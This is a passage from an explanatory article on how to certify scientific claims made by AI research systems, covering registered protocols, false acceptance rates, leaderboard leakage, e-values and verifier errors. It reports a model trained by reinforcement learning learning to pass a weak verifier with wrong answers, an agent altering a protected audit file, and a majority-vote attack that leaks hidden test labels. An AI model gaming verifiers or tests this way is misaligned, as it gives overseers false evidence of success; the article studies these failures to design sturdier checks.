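7. *Conditions for withdrawal.* The laboratory withdraws the certificate if it finds test images in the training data or a fault in the scoring program.

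If the claim is vague, the company can choose its meaning after seeing the results. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gives a simple test for this, which is whether a third party could decide yes or no without guessing. A claim fails if it calls something "better" or "effective" without a measurable criterion.

A precise claim can still mislead if it doesn't state its scope. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, became known for discovering 43 new materials. According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026), the evidence after a correction supported a narrower claim, that A-Lab had made a set of target compounds under stated criteria. Whether the compounds were new depended on further checks of their structure and of existing databases. Li recommends publishing each claim with the stronger claim that the evidence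 does not support. On a certificate for an image-recognition test, this would be a line saying that the test does not show a general improvement in image recognition.

Without a definition of admissible evidence, the company could submit only the luckiest of its ten runs. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes a system in which each item of evidence consists of an action, its observed output and a saved file such as a log, and a claim also needs independent verification. The evidence must also support the published version of the claim, because the company could publish a later, bolder draft than the one a reviewer approved. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* lists this among the failures to prevent, but has no data on how often it happens.

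Choices left open until the scores are known can decide the verdict. Suppose the old method has an average error of 20.1% and the new one 19.4%, a difference of 0.7 points, which is too small for the claim to pass. One of the ten new models had an error of 20.5%. If the laboratory decides that this run was faulty and excludes it, the other nine average 19.28%, the difference rises to 0.82 points, and the claim passes. The decision might be right, but nobody can tell whether the laboratory would also have excluded a run that helped the claim.

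A rule must also name who applies it. *Paper Pilot* (2026), which presents an AI system for writing scientific manuscripts, sets criteria that stop a section from going forward and gives the manuscript's owner the authority to let it through. This is a sensible way to control quality within a project, but it isn't certification, because the owner is also the proposer.

The laboratory's original rule had no "inconclusive" verdict, so it would often reject true claims. Suppose the new method lowers the average error by one point, and single runs of either method vary with a standard deviation of 0.65 points. The difference between two averages of ten runs has a standard error of 0.65 × √(2/10), or about 0.29 points. The measured difference therefore falls below 0.8 points about a quarter of the time, and the original rule then rejects the claim. Under the longer rule, nearly all of these cases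 end as "inconclusive", and fewer than 1% of tests reject the true claim.

Some systems treat missing evidence as a refutation. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026), the verdict "refute" covers claims for which a thorough search finds no support. This rule may work for claims that many people have studied, but it would label every new, untested claim as refuted. *AutoResearch* instead separates "falsified" from "inconclusive".

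Finally, the rule sets conditions for withdrawing a certificate, because a certificate records what the evidence supported on a certain date. Li describes such support as a licence to make a claim, which stronger evidence can later revoke. Without these conditions, the company can keep advertising a certificate after someone finds test images in the training data, and a rival can demand its withdrawal over any complaint.

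### Why a strength should not offset a failure

Many reviewers score work on several criteria and add up the marks, which can let a claim pass despite a serious flaw. Suppose the laboratory gave marks out of ten for precision, reproducibility, novelty and fairness of the comparison, and accepted any claim that averaged at least seven. A claim with ten for each of the first three and zero for fairness would pass with an average of 7.5. But the other marks would count for little, because the laboratory would have measured the wrong thing.

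*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to assess people's skill with AI, calls a rule *non-compensatory* if each requirement has to be met separately. Under such a rule, a person's high opinion of their own skill, for example, cannot replace successfully checking a claim. The review recommends these rules as a design option but does not test whether they misclassify fewer people.

*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Brain Researcher, a system that uses hard and soft constraints to govern how AI agents analyse brain scans. An analysis that breaks a *hard constraint* is invalid, however novel it is. For example, an agent must not choose a predictive model's inputs using the same data on which it later tests the model, because this inflates the measured accuracy. A *soft constraint* covers choices that experts could defend either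 way, such as whether to remove a signal shared by the whole brain. The agent may make either choice if it reports the results of both or adds a caveat.

Separate requirements also make it more likely that a sound claim will be rejected. If a sound claim has a 95% chance of meeting each of seven independent requirements, it has only a 70% chance of meeting them all. A rule should therefore have hard requirements only where a failure would make the rest of the evidence worthless. Trade-offs within a single requirement are harmless. For example, the laboratory can make up for noisy runs by training more models.

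### The Discovery Certification Protocol

In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) wrote a detailed rule for one kind of claim and tried it on several cases. Their first example is an agent that runs 87 experiments and reports a program with a high score. The score may be genuine, but if the same model could have written an equally good program from public information without running any experiments, the agent's research contributed nothing to the result.

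The Discovery Certification Protocol has three requirements, called gates. Before the agent starts, the researchers register the task, the model, the budget, the baseline, the scoring and the statistical analysis.

1. *Useful improvement.* The agent commits to a final output, and an evaluator scores it on a *sealed test*, whose data and scores the agent could not see beforehand. The lower confidence limit for the gain over the baseline must reach a registered minimum.
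2. *No recovery without the research.* Fresh agents running the same model get the same starting information, tools and budget, along with every web page that the original agent read. They do not get its history or any new measurements. These challengers may use any valid method. If one of them comes within a small registered tolerance of the original score, it has *recovered* the result, and the claim fails.
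3. *An effect of feedback.* This gate is optional. Fresh agents continue in pairs from the same saved point. One agent in each pair receives the true results of its experiments, and the other receives neutral messages that contain no results. The agents with true results must reach the target more often, by a registered margin. A further check compares two kinds of neutral message on tasks where they should make no difference.

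The protocol gives one verdict on the first two gates and another on feedback. Each verdict can be "pass", "refuted", "inconclusive" or "not evaluated", and an inconclusive verdict must be attributed to either an incomplete audit or statistical uncertainty.

The rule is non-compensatory, meaning that a strong result on one gate cannot make up for failing another. In a test on a packing problem, the agent scored 0.935 against a baseline of 0.914, more than twice the required gain. The claim was still refuted at the second gate, because one challenger produced two valid solutions that scored 0.936. Only the score counts at this gate, so nobody had to judge whether the challenger's method resembled the agent's. This makes the gate much easier to apply than a requirement that the idea be original.

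### What 96 failed attempts establish

If no challenger recovers the result, a recovery may still be possible but rare. To limit how common it could be, suppose that each attempt succeeds with the same probability *p* and that the attempts are independent. All *n* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The researchers choose a small error rate α and rule out every value of *p* for which *n* failures in a row would have a probability below α. The largest value left satisfies

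(1 − *p*)ⁿ = α, and therefore *p* = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

With 96 failures in 96 attempts and α = 0.01, the upper bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.01^(1/96) = 0.0468. The researchers can therefore say with 99% confidence that a new attempt has at most a 4.68% chance of success. They had registered a limit of 5%, for which 90 straight failures would have been enough.

The limit applies to a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds 4.68% of the time, someone who makes 15 attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. The audit can also easily miss rarer routes to the same score. A route that works 1% of the time has a 61.9% chance (1 − 0.99^96) of showing up at least once in 96 attempts. The other 38.1% of the time, the result passes even though the route exists. With 384 attempts, the chance of exposing the route rises to 97.9%, and the upper limit on *p* falls to 1.19%.

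One recovery is enough to refute the claim, so each further attempt adds to the risk of failing, and the proposer has a reason to want a small audit. The protocol fixes the number of attempts at registration so that the proposer can't end the audit early while there are still no recoveries.

### Results on the Yacht and Ionosphere data

Two of the cases used real datasets, Yacht (measurements of hulls and their speeds) and Ionosphere (radar returns). In each case, four on-off choices, such as whether to rescale the data, defined 16 ways to analyse the dataset. The agent had to complete a table showing how well each of the 16 performed. It started with two of the values, chose eight more to measure and predicted the last six. The score depended on how accurately the table gave the effect of changing one choice while the others stayed the same.

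| | Yacht | Ionosphere |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 0.000 | 0.099 |
| Agent's score | 0.768 | 0.655 |
| Score needed for a recovery | 0.718 | 0.605 |
| Best challenger's score | 0.464 | 0.417 |
| Recoveries by challengers | 0 of 96 | 0 of 96 |
| Fresh runs that reached the target with true results | 9 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Fresh runs that reached the target with neutral messages | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
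| 99% interval for the effect of feedback | −0.08 to 0.57 | 0.09 to 0.78 |

Both results passed the first two gates, but the second was easy to pass because the evaluator copied the agent's eight measured values straight into its table, while the challengers had to guess them. On Ionosphere, a table with the eight measured values and no real predictions would score 0.426, which is more than the best challenger scored. The zero recoveries are therefore mainly evidence that the measurements contained information the model could not guess. The agent's predictions did matter, because the measured values alone would not have reached the recovery score in either case.

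In fresh runs that started again with true results, agents reached the target 30% of the time on Yacht and 53% on Ionosphere. A pass certifies the score from one run, so a buyer of the agent's services should not expect that score every time.

The verdict on feedback was inconclusive for both Ionosphere and Yacht, and a rule with only the verdicts "pass" and "refuted" would have misdescribed both results. On Ionosphere, the interval lies above zero, so feedback very probably helped, but the rule required a lower limit of at least 0.30. With 30 pairs and no successes among the neutral runs, meeting that limit required 23 successes among the runs with true results, and there were only 16. The check on neutral messages also narrowly failed to show that they were equivalent. On Yacht, the interval includes zero, and the audit was incomplete because one agent altered a protected file.

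The protocol can return a pass on feedback. In two simulated tasks the researchers designed, speeding up a database and controlling a catalyst, all 30 runs with true results reached the target and none of the 30 neutral runs did. Auditing tasks of this size is also cheap. The database case took 504 model sessions and cost about $61.

### Why there is no formal certificate

Ning and colleagues described every pass as a local decision and issued no formal certificate. Under their protocol, only an independent authority can issue one. That authority must approve the question and the challengers' resources, hold the sealed test, secure the records before the run and countersign the verdict. In these trials, the researchers who wrote the rule also ran the agents and collected the records, so this was a first-party check under the ISO and IEC definition.

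The trials show why an outside authority is useful. In three cases, the researchers changed the rule, or the program that applied it, after the work had started:

- In the database case, they corrected a fault in how the program checked the order in which agents read and wrote files. The verdict on feedback changed from "inconclusive" to "pass".
- On Ionosphere, they decided to count a run that timed out as a failed attempt. No verdict changed.
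- On a third real dataset, Dry Bean, one challenger had created an extra file in a reserved folder, which made the audit incomplete. After seeing the scores from the second gate, the researchers decided that such a file was harmless, and both verdicts became "pass". They label this result exploratory and do not count it among their main findings.

Each change looks defensible, and Ning and colleagues publish the original verdicts next to the new ones. But every change that affected a verdict turned it into a pass. A company with a product to sell could also find defensible reasons for such changes, so someone other than the proposer should have to approve them.

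### What a pass does not certify

A pass applies only to the registered test. The Yacht result concerns 16 ways of analysing one dataset and is not evidence about which of them would work best on other data. A pass also does not mean that the result is new to science. The protocol's records mark historical priority as "not assessed", and a historian or specialist would have to search the literature to determine it.

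A stronger challenger might also reach the same score by reasoning alone, even though these failed. On the real datasets, the challengers ran a fast DeepSeek model at a low effort setting, for at most three sessions of four minutes each. This matches what the original agent had, so it is the right comparison for testing whether that agent's research helped. The controls don't rule out success by a stronger challenger, because on these datasets they only tested whether an agent could copy a marker from a file and finish the task. All 45 passed, which shows that the file system worked but very little about the agents' ability.

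Publication complicates later challenges because a new agent may recover the result by reading about it. The protocol therefore distinguishes two kinds of later audit. One restricts agents to what was available before publication and can test the original claim. The other lets agents use later knowledge, so it measures only how easy the result is to reach today. A condition for withdrawal should make the same distinction.

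Readers may also think a certificate shows more than it does. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) uses the term *acceptance collapse* for treating a score or a finished report as if other researchers had already judged and used the result. The paper objects to letting success on benchmarks replace criticism from people in the field, not to benchmarks themselves.

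### Whether written rules help AI verifiers

Ordinary code can apply the protocol's rule because every requirement is a number or a record. Many other rules need a verifier that understands the subject, and a language model might not apply them as an expert would. *VerifiedLab* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on papers about perovskite solar cells. One model read each paper and filled in up to 97 fields about its best device. A second model, the verifier, compared each entry with the experts' entry and decided whether they meant the same thing. The written rules required it, for example, to accept alternative chemical names and equivalent units, and to reject reversed ratios and layers in the wrong order.

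The researchers first compared three commercial models with experts on 1,460 decisions from one collection of papers and 1,940 from another. The models already agreed with the experts most of the time. With the rules, they disagreed on only a few decisions in every thousand, and the weakest model improved the most.

Ten open-weight models then received 9,700 decisions each. Code settled the cases with a missing entry, which left 5,198 for the models to judge. Almost every model did better with the rules. In three of the four model families, the smallest model with rules did better than the largest without them, and in the fourth the difference was too small to tell which did better. For this task, a laboratory could gain more from writing good rules than from switching to a larger model.

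However, nearly every decision that the rules changed went from "reject" to "accept", usually because the two entries had the same meaning but different wording. Two models that already accepted too many wrong entries did not improve. Certification depends heavily on avoiding false acceptances, but the data test this only weakly because about 4,600 of the pairs matched and only 548 did not. A verifier that accepted every pair would still have been right 89% of the time.

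Two other features of the study limit what it shows about scientific claims. OpenAI's o3 produced the reference labels for the ten open-weight models, using the same rules. The researchers had checked o3 against experts, but some of the gain may still come from copying o3's conventions. The verifiers also had the experts' answer, which is rarely available for a new claim.

The study shows that written rules have a practical advantage, because people can find and repair mistakes in them. The verifiers did worse on two fields because the rules for those fields were faulty, and the researchers corrected those rules in the next version. A certificate should therefore identify the version of the rule used to issue it.

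### Scales of verdicts

"Accept", "reject" and "inconclusive" are enough for a claim about one number. For claims that depend on how researchers analyse the data, Chen and colleagues use six verdicts in Brain Researcher:

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Accepted | The claim holds in most of the acceptable analyses, no single reasonable choice reverses it, and it passes every required check |
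| Qualified | The claim holds only under named conditions |
| Revised | The researchers changed the target, measurement or plan after a failed check, and the new version passed the same rules |
| Blocked | A problem such as a small sample prevents an exploratory result from counting as confirmed |
| Rejected | The claim fails the relevant statistical test, replication or other requirement for support |
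| Deferred | The claim passes an internal check but still awaits another, such as replication elsewhere |

The extra verdicts were useful for one hypothesis about schizophrenia, that patients differ from healthy people more in the connections between brain networks than in those within them. Brain Researcher compared 24 combinations of analytic choices, and 12 supported the hypothesis. Every analysis that used either of two common measures of correlation supported it, and none that used either of two other measures of dependence did. The verdict was "qualified", with a note of which measures gave which result, a pattern that "accept" or "reject" would have hidden.

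A "qualified" verdict may be too easy to earn, though. Only 18.8% of the analyses supported a related hypothesis, but it still received that verdict because the support came from identifiable groups of analyses. If researchers can divide hundreds of analyses in many ways, some group will often support a claim by chance. A stricter rule would require naming the groups in advance, which was not possible here because the review came after the analyses were finished.

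Li's scale grades the strength of the claim instead of the outcome of a review:

| Level | What researchers may claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI proposed a possible mechanism or candidate | Consistency with the literature |
| 1 | A model or simulation supports it | Computational tests with baselines |
| 2 | An experiment supports it in the system studied | A controlled experiment |
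| 3 | Independent data or experiments support it | Another laboratory, group of subjects or dataset |
| 4 | The mechanism is stable under intervention | Deliberate changes to the suspected cause, with negative controls |
| 5 | The regularity holds across conditions | Replication in several contexts, with stated limits |
| 6 | The finding can support a practical use | Evidence on safety, efficacy and deployment |

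Google's Co-Scientist, for example, proposed existing drugs as treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and some of them acted against certain leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Li accepts the claim that those drugs acted against those cells, but claiming that the system discovered new treatments would require evidence much higher on the scale.

The two scales complement each other. A reviewer could reject "this drug treats leukaemia" and accept "this drug killed these cells", and the levels help the reviewer find wording that the evidence supports. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a writing system, AutoPaper, that uses both ideas. AutoPaper grades the evidence for a sentence on a scale that includes "unverified", "pilot", "replicated" and "contradictory". It then keeps, weakens or removes the sentence,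 or lists the work still needed to support it.

Research can meet Li's levels out of order. A single laboratory may show that a mechanism is stable under intervention (level 4) before anyone has repeated the work (level 3), although Li assumes that evidence for a stronger claim supports every weaker one. A certificate that lists replication and causal evidence separately would avoid this problem and fit Li's view that support has several dimensions. The scale is a conceptual proposal, and Li expects each field to set its own thresholds.

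### Judgement that a rule cannot state

A common objection to explicit rules is that experts know more than they can write down. *Symposium* (2026), which proposes a shared record for AI research agents, argues that a verdict on a complex claim is not a simple computation with a yes-or-no answer. Its agents must write their verdict, their reasoning and the purpose of the inquiry in prose. The purpose matters because it determines how much harm a wrong verdict would do. The evidence for the new training method may justify trying it on one small model, but not rebuilding a company's products around it.

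The schizophrenia study supports the objection. An AI agent counted every statistically significant difference as evidence for the hypothesis, including differences in the opposite direction, which made the support look nearly universal. Brain Researcher's automated review did not catch the mistake because it had no rule about the direction of an effect. A person found it by inspecting the code and the results.

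Even a rule that looks mechanical relies on judgement to set its numbers. Ning and colleagues required a lower limit of 0.30 for the effect of feedback. If they had required only an effect above zero, the Ionosphere data would have met that requirement. The right threshold can't be calculated, because it depends on how large an effect is worth certifying.

Defenders of explicit rules can accept all this and reply that a rule can state where judgement enters and who exercised it. Before an analysis begins, Brain Researcher records which person or program approved, changed or stopped the plan, and why. If the written rules cannot settle a question later, the system can pass it to an expert. The system described in *Theoria* (2026), which checks informal reasoning step by step, goes further by turning some unstated knowledge into explicit premises. A step that relies on an unstated convention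 can pass only if practitioners would assume the convention by default, a published source states it, and adding it removes the objection completely. The system records the convention with the verdict, so a critic can dispute it.

This reply is convincing but incomplete. An auditor can confirm that a qualified person made the decision and gave a reason, but may not be able to tell whether the decision was right. Someone also has to recognise when a case needs judgement, and no rule can list every such case in advance. But a written rule can preserve what an expert has noticed. After the mistake in the schizophrenia study, the researchers added a check that the direction of an effect matches the hypothesis, so catching that error no longer depends on a careful reader.

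## How often a certification rule accepts false claims

Even a well-written rule accepts some false claims. The *false acceptance rate*, written *f* below, is the share of false claims that a rule accepts. Someone who reads a certificate needs to know the chance that the certified claim is false, which depends on *f* but also on the share of submitted claims that were true.

### The share of true claims among those submitted

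Suppose proposers submit 1,000 claims, of which 5% are true, and the rule accepts 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. It certifies 40 of the 50 true claims and about 48 of the 950 false ones. So 54% of the certificates are wrong, even though the rule rejects 95% of false claims. If π is the share of submitted claims that are true and *s* is the share of true claims that the rule accepts, then

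share of certificates that are wrong = (1 − π)*f* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*)

With the same rule, the result changes greatly with π:

| True claims among 1,000 | True claims certified | False claims certified | Certificates that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | about 50 | 86% |
| 50 | 40 | about 48 | 54% |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 20% |
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 6% |

If only 5% of claims are true, *f* has to fall to about 0.2% before 95% of the certificates are right.

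AI can lower π by making guesses easy to submit. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which AI screened 700 of Paul Erdős's problems that a database listed as open, and human experts then evaluated the results. They classified 13 as addressed, five by seemingly new solutions and eight by solutions already in the literature. If the AI had submitted an answer to all 700 problems and only those 13 had been right, a rule with *f* = 5% would have certified about 34 wrong answers.

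Newer models solve more of these problems, so a laboratory has to estimate π again for each proposer. It can use the earlier formula for the share of defective items in a pile. In the example, the rule accepts 8.75% of all claims, so the share of claims that are true is (8.75 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 5%.

### Repeated attempts

A proposer whose false claim fails can run the experiment again. If a false claim passes each independent attempt with probability *f*, the formula behind Ning and colleagues' bound gives a probability of 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ that it passes at least once in *n* attempts. This is 64% for *f* = 5% and *n* = 20. If proposers make up to 20 attempts for each of the 1,000 claims, nearly all of the 50 true claims pass, but so do about 609 of the 950 false ones, and 92% of the certificates are wrong.

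Attempts are independent only if something random changes between them, such as the data or the random seeds. A proposer who resubmits the same files to the same program gets the same verdict.

Readers can correct for repeated attempts if they know about the failures. Under this rule, a true claim is 16 times as likely to pass as a false one (80% against 5%), so a pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 16. A failure multiplies them by 0.21 (20% against 95%). One pass and two failures multiply the odds by 16 × 0.21², or about 0.7, so the claim ends up slightly less credible than before testing. One pass and 19 failures are overwhelming evidence against the claim.

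Suppose the proposer reports only the pass, and readers suspect up to 20 attempts. After 20 attempts, nearly every true claim and 64% of false ones would have passed, so the pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only about 1.6. Readers have to discount a rival's pass in the same way, even if the rival succeeded on the first try, because they can't tell the two cases apart. Proposers who pass honestly therefore benefit from a rule that makes everyone report every attempt.

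If the laboratory knows the number of attempts in advance, it can also tighten the threshold. Allowing a false acceptance rate of 0.25% on each of 20 attempts keeps the total below 5%.

Ding and colleagues found released code for 83% of the research systems they examined, but readers cannot tell from code how many times the proposer ran it. The count of attempts should also include those by every other proposer who tests the claim. If twenty companies each test the same false claim once and one passes, that company can truthfully report a single attempt, and only a shared register would show the other nineteen.

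### How returned scores leak the test

A proposer who sees a score after each attempt can do better than trying again blindly. Suppose a test has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, and the organiser returns an exact score for every submission. The proposer submits 1,000 lists of random guesses, and about half score slightly above 50% by luck. The proposer then combines these better lists by majority vote at each position, so their small advantages add up. The combined list scores about 61% on the test, or about 81% if the proposer starts with 10,000 random lists, but it would still score 50% on new data.

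Blum and Hardt (2015) described this attack in *The Ladder* and tested it on simulated data. They used 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The attack raised that score, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%.

Honest analysts can overestimate accuracy by reusing test data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated data with 10,000 variables and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. An analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training data and in the *holdout*, the data reserved for testing. A classifier built from 500 of these variables appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets. Its accuracy on the holdout was inflated because the analyst had also used the holdout to choose the variables.

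Returning only "accept" or "reject" leaks less information, but still some. After ten verdicts, a proposer could have seen any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences and have a different next claim ready for each. If each of those claims would pass by luck with probability at most β, the one the proposer submits passes by luck with probability at most 1,024 × β. Dwork and colleagues prove the same bound for any k bits of information, with 2ᵏ in place of 1,024.

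### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Two methods from 2015 limit the leak by controlling what the proposer sees. The first, by Dwork and colleagues, is an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can study the training data freely but can reach the holdout only through the algorithm:

1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy.
2. The algorithm computes it on the training data and on the holdout.
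3. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds random noise, it returns the training value. The analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout value with noise added and deducts one from a budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise keeps the answers from depending much on any single example. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer before the budget runs out is close to the true value, even if each question depends on all the earlier answers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided the analyst rarely overfits. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout's accuracy estimate was close to the true 50%. When 20 of the variables were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

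The theorem's guarantee requires far more data than most laboratories have. Under the theorem's constants, answering 1,000 questions to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, with a budget of ten, takes about 69 million holdout examples. The simulation used 10,000 holdout examples and smaller settings than the proof requires, so its success is experimental evidence that the theorem's guarantee does not cover.

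Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* is simpler and guarantees less. The organiser keeps each participant's best score so far. If a new submission beats it by more than a set margin, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the participant sees the old best score again. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a margin of 0.01 allows only about a hundred improvements, however many submissions the participant makes.

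With *k* submissions and *n* test examples, the error in the best published score is at most on the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). For 4,000 examples, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions raises this bound by only about 11%. The guarantee covers the best score, not every submission's score, which is enough for a competition or for a claim to have beaten a record.

Blum and Hardt also recomputed the ranking of a real competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests, using 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. A version of the Ladder that sets its own margin produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's system. Because little overfitting had occurred in that competition, the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest. The evidence that it resists cheating comes from the simulated attack.

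Participants can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company with a thousand agents could easily open a thousand accounts, so the organiser has to count submissions by owner.

### Scores from the system's own objective

An AI system can also overfit to a verifier that is part of its own search. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Auditing Discovery Claims* using RNA, a chain molecule that folds when some of its units pair up. A design system has to find a sequence that folds into a target shape. Laboratory tests are slow, so programs called predictors are used to assess the fold. The study used 60 targets whose pairs cross one another, which makes folding hard to predict.

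A system that searched for sequences until one predictor accepted them solved 43 of 60 targets according to that predictor. When three predictors had to accept a design, it solved one. On the same 43 targets, a predictor that the system had never used accepted 2 of its designs, compared with 26 from an existing design program.

Chen and colleagues therefore report three scores separately:

- The *in-objective* score comes from predictors that the system consults during its search.
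- The *held-out* score comes from a predictor that plays no part in the search.
- The *mixed* score requires both kinds to agree.

Each system also has to commit to a design before the held-out predictor runs. This makes overfitting to the other predictors visible, though it doesn't prevent it. Without the commitment, a system could use the held-out predictor to choose among its candidates, and the drop from 43 to 1 might never appear.

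Chen and colleagues also applied the audit to their main system, which searches for designs that satisfy two predictors at once. It solved between 3 and 8 of the 60 targets on the mixed score in five runs, but did no better than an undirected search with the same allowance. Targets that a random sequence already solved accounted for 84% of its advantage over the one-predictor system. The held-out score favoured it only weakly. They conclude that the system is a random search with a better test of success but no better guidance.

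If no system did well on the test, the test might be too insensitive, but two procedures written by AI models did well. On targets that both they and the main system had solved by the in-objective score, the held-out predictor confirmed 29.3% of the AI-written procedures' designs and 9.5% of the main system's. The AI-written procedures also queried the predictors less often. Only these two of the six AI-written procedures ran without failures, so the result does not extend to AI-written procedures in general.

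The held-out scores may still be too favorable. The held-out predictor often agrees with one of the predictors used in the search, so the verifiers are correlated, and nobody made the molecules to see how they fold. Chen and colleagues say the experiment that most needs to be done is a test with a predictor from a different class of model.

### Evidence that survives repeated testing

Laboratories often want to keep testing until the answer is clear. *E-values* allow this, unlike ordinary significance tests. An e-value is a nonnegative number computed from data. If the claim is false, the e-value is at most 1 on average, so a large value is evidence for the claim.

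Suppose the laboratory in the invented example trains pairs of models, one with each method, and records which model in each pair has the lower error. It starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 when the new method wins and by 0.5 when it loses. If the claim is false and the new method is no better, each method wins half the time. The average multiplier is then 1, so the average total stays at 1 however many pairs the laboratory trains.

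The laboratory accepts the claim when the total reaches 1/α, where α is the highest false acceptance rate it will tolerate. For α = 5%, the total must reach 20. Eight straight wins would be enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. If the claim is false, the total cannot average more than 1, so it can end at 20 or more at most 5% of the time. The same limit holds when the laboratory checks the total after every pair and stops as soon as it reaches 20.

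A false claim has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent tests at the ordinary 5% level. E-values avoid this problem because each failed attempt lowers the combined e-value. The guarantee disappears if the proposer leaves out failed attempts, so the rule has to include every attempt. The 5% limit also applies to each claim separately, so someone who submits a thousand false claims can still expect up to 50 acceptances.

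### POPPER and AI-generated hypotheses

POPPER is a system that uses e-values to test hypotheses written in ordinary language. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, named it after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute their theories. One AI agent designs a test of something the hypothesis implies, and another model discards tests that have too little to do with it. A further agent writes and runs the analysis and reports a p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme if there is no effect. POPPER converts the p-value *p* into an e-value by the formula

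*e* = κ × *p*^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

The published example, which fits κ = 1/2 and so *e* = 1/(2√*p*), tested the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. A test of interactions between proteins gave *p* = 1, which lowered the combined *e*-value to 0.5. A test of gene activity across tissues gave *p* = 0.0088, which raised it to 2.67. The next test produced no p-value. The last, on rare genetic variants, gave *p* = 0.00047, which brought the combined value to 30.78, above the 10 needed for α = 10%. The three p-values alone would give about 61, so POPPER seems to have cautiously counted the missing p-value as *p* = 1.

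This flexibility means that a single test needs stronger evidence. With this formula, it needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less to reach 10, while an ordinary test at the same level needs only 0.10 or less.

POPPER's limit on false acceptances depends on three assumptions. If the main hypothesis is false, every effect that POPPER tests for must also be absent. Each e-value must be valid given the data POPPER has already used, so the design agent sees only the names and descriptions of tables and columns. The decision to stop must depend only on data already seen.

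Huang and colleagues tested POPPER with α = 10% on 86 published findings from six fields and on claims about which genes regulate two immune proteins. They made false claims by shuffling columns of the data. The table gives the results for the published findings and for interleukin-2:

| Version | False claims accepted, six fields | False claims accepted, interleukin-2 | True claims accepted, six fields | True claims accepted, interleukin-2 |
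|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.3% | 8.2% | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| Without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 61.0% | 89.7% |
| With an older way of combining p-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23.0% | 78.0% | 84.4% | 83.5% |

The weaker model accepted 78% of false claims about interleukin-2, although the mathematics was the same. The theorem assumes valid p-values and relevant tests, and the weaker model evidently did not supply them reliably. Even in the main version, people who examined the failures traced 36% of them to misread p-values and 17% to tests that the hypothesis did not imply. These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes.

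One assumption is harder to test. A language model's training data may include papers that analysed the same public datasets, and those papers may show which tests will succeed. Shuffling the data destroys any patterns the model could have learned from those papers, so these experiments would not reveal the problem.

Nine computational biologists tried the interleukin-2 task and had error rates similar to POPPER's, though the group was too small to show modest differences. POPPER was 9.7 times faster. A faster system can test many more unlikely hypotheses, so the share of hypotheses that are true matters more. If 5% of 1,000 hypotheses about interleukin-2 were true, then at the rates Huang and colleagues measured, POPPER would accept 29 true hypotheses and about 78 false ones. They leave controlling the share of accepted hypotheses that are false to future work.

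### When the verdict becomes a training reward

The value of *f* depends on which false claims the proposer submits, so it is not the fixed number assumed so far. Developers often train models by *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If the reward is a verifier's "accept", training reinforces every claim the verifier accepts, including false ones.

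In a simple experiment, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026, *Verifier Errors in RLVR*) trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence, using a verifier that checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The verifier had not changed, but it now accepted more than 99% of the wrong answers because the model had learned to give wrong answers with the last two digits right.

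The training record could not have revealed the accepted errors. It contains prompts, answers and verdicts, and it would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can detect accepted errors from such a record alone. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted answers in full and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct.

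They had designed the task to be exploitable, and the model had seen examples of the trick before the rewards began. The harm was much smaller in an experiment with ordinary programming tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 Python tasks. One group's rewards were based on the original tests, about three per task, and the other's on about a hundred extra tests per task. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, and nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs from the main model contained real bugs. Yet on new tasks the two groups differed by only 0.20 points, with an upper limit of 0.75.

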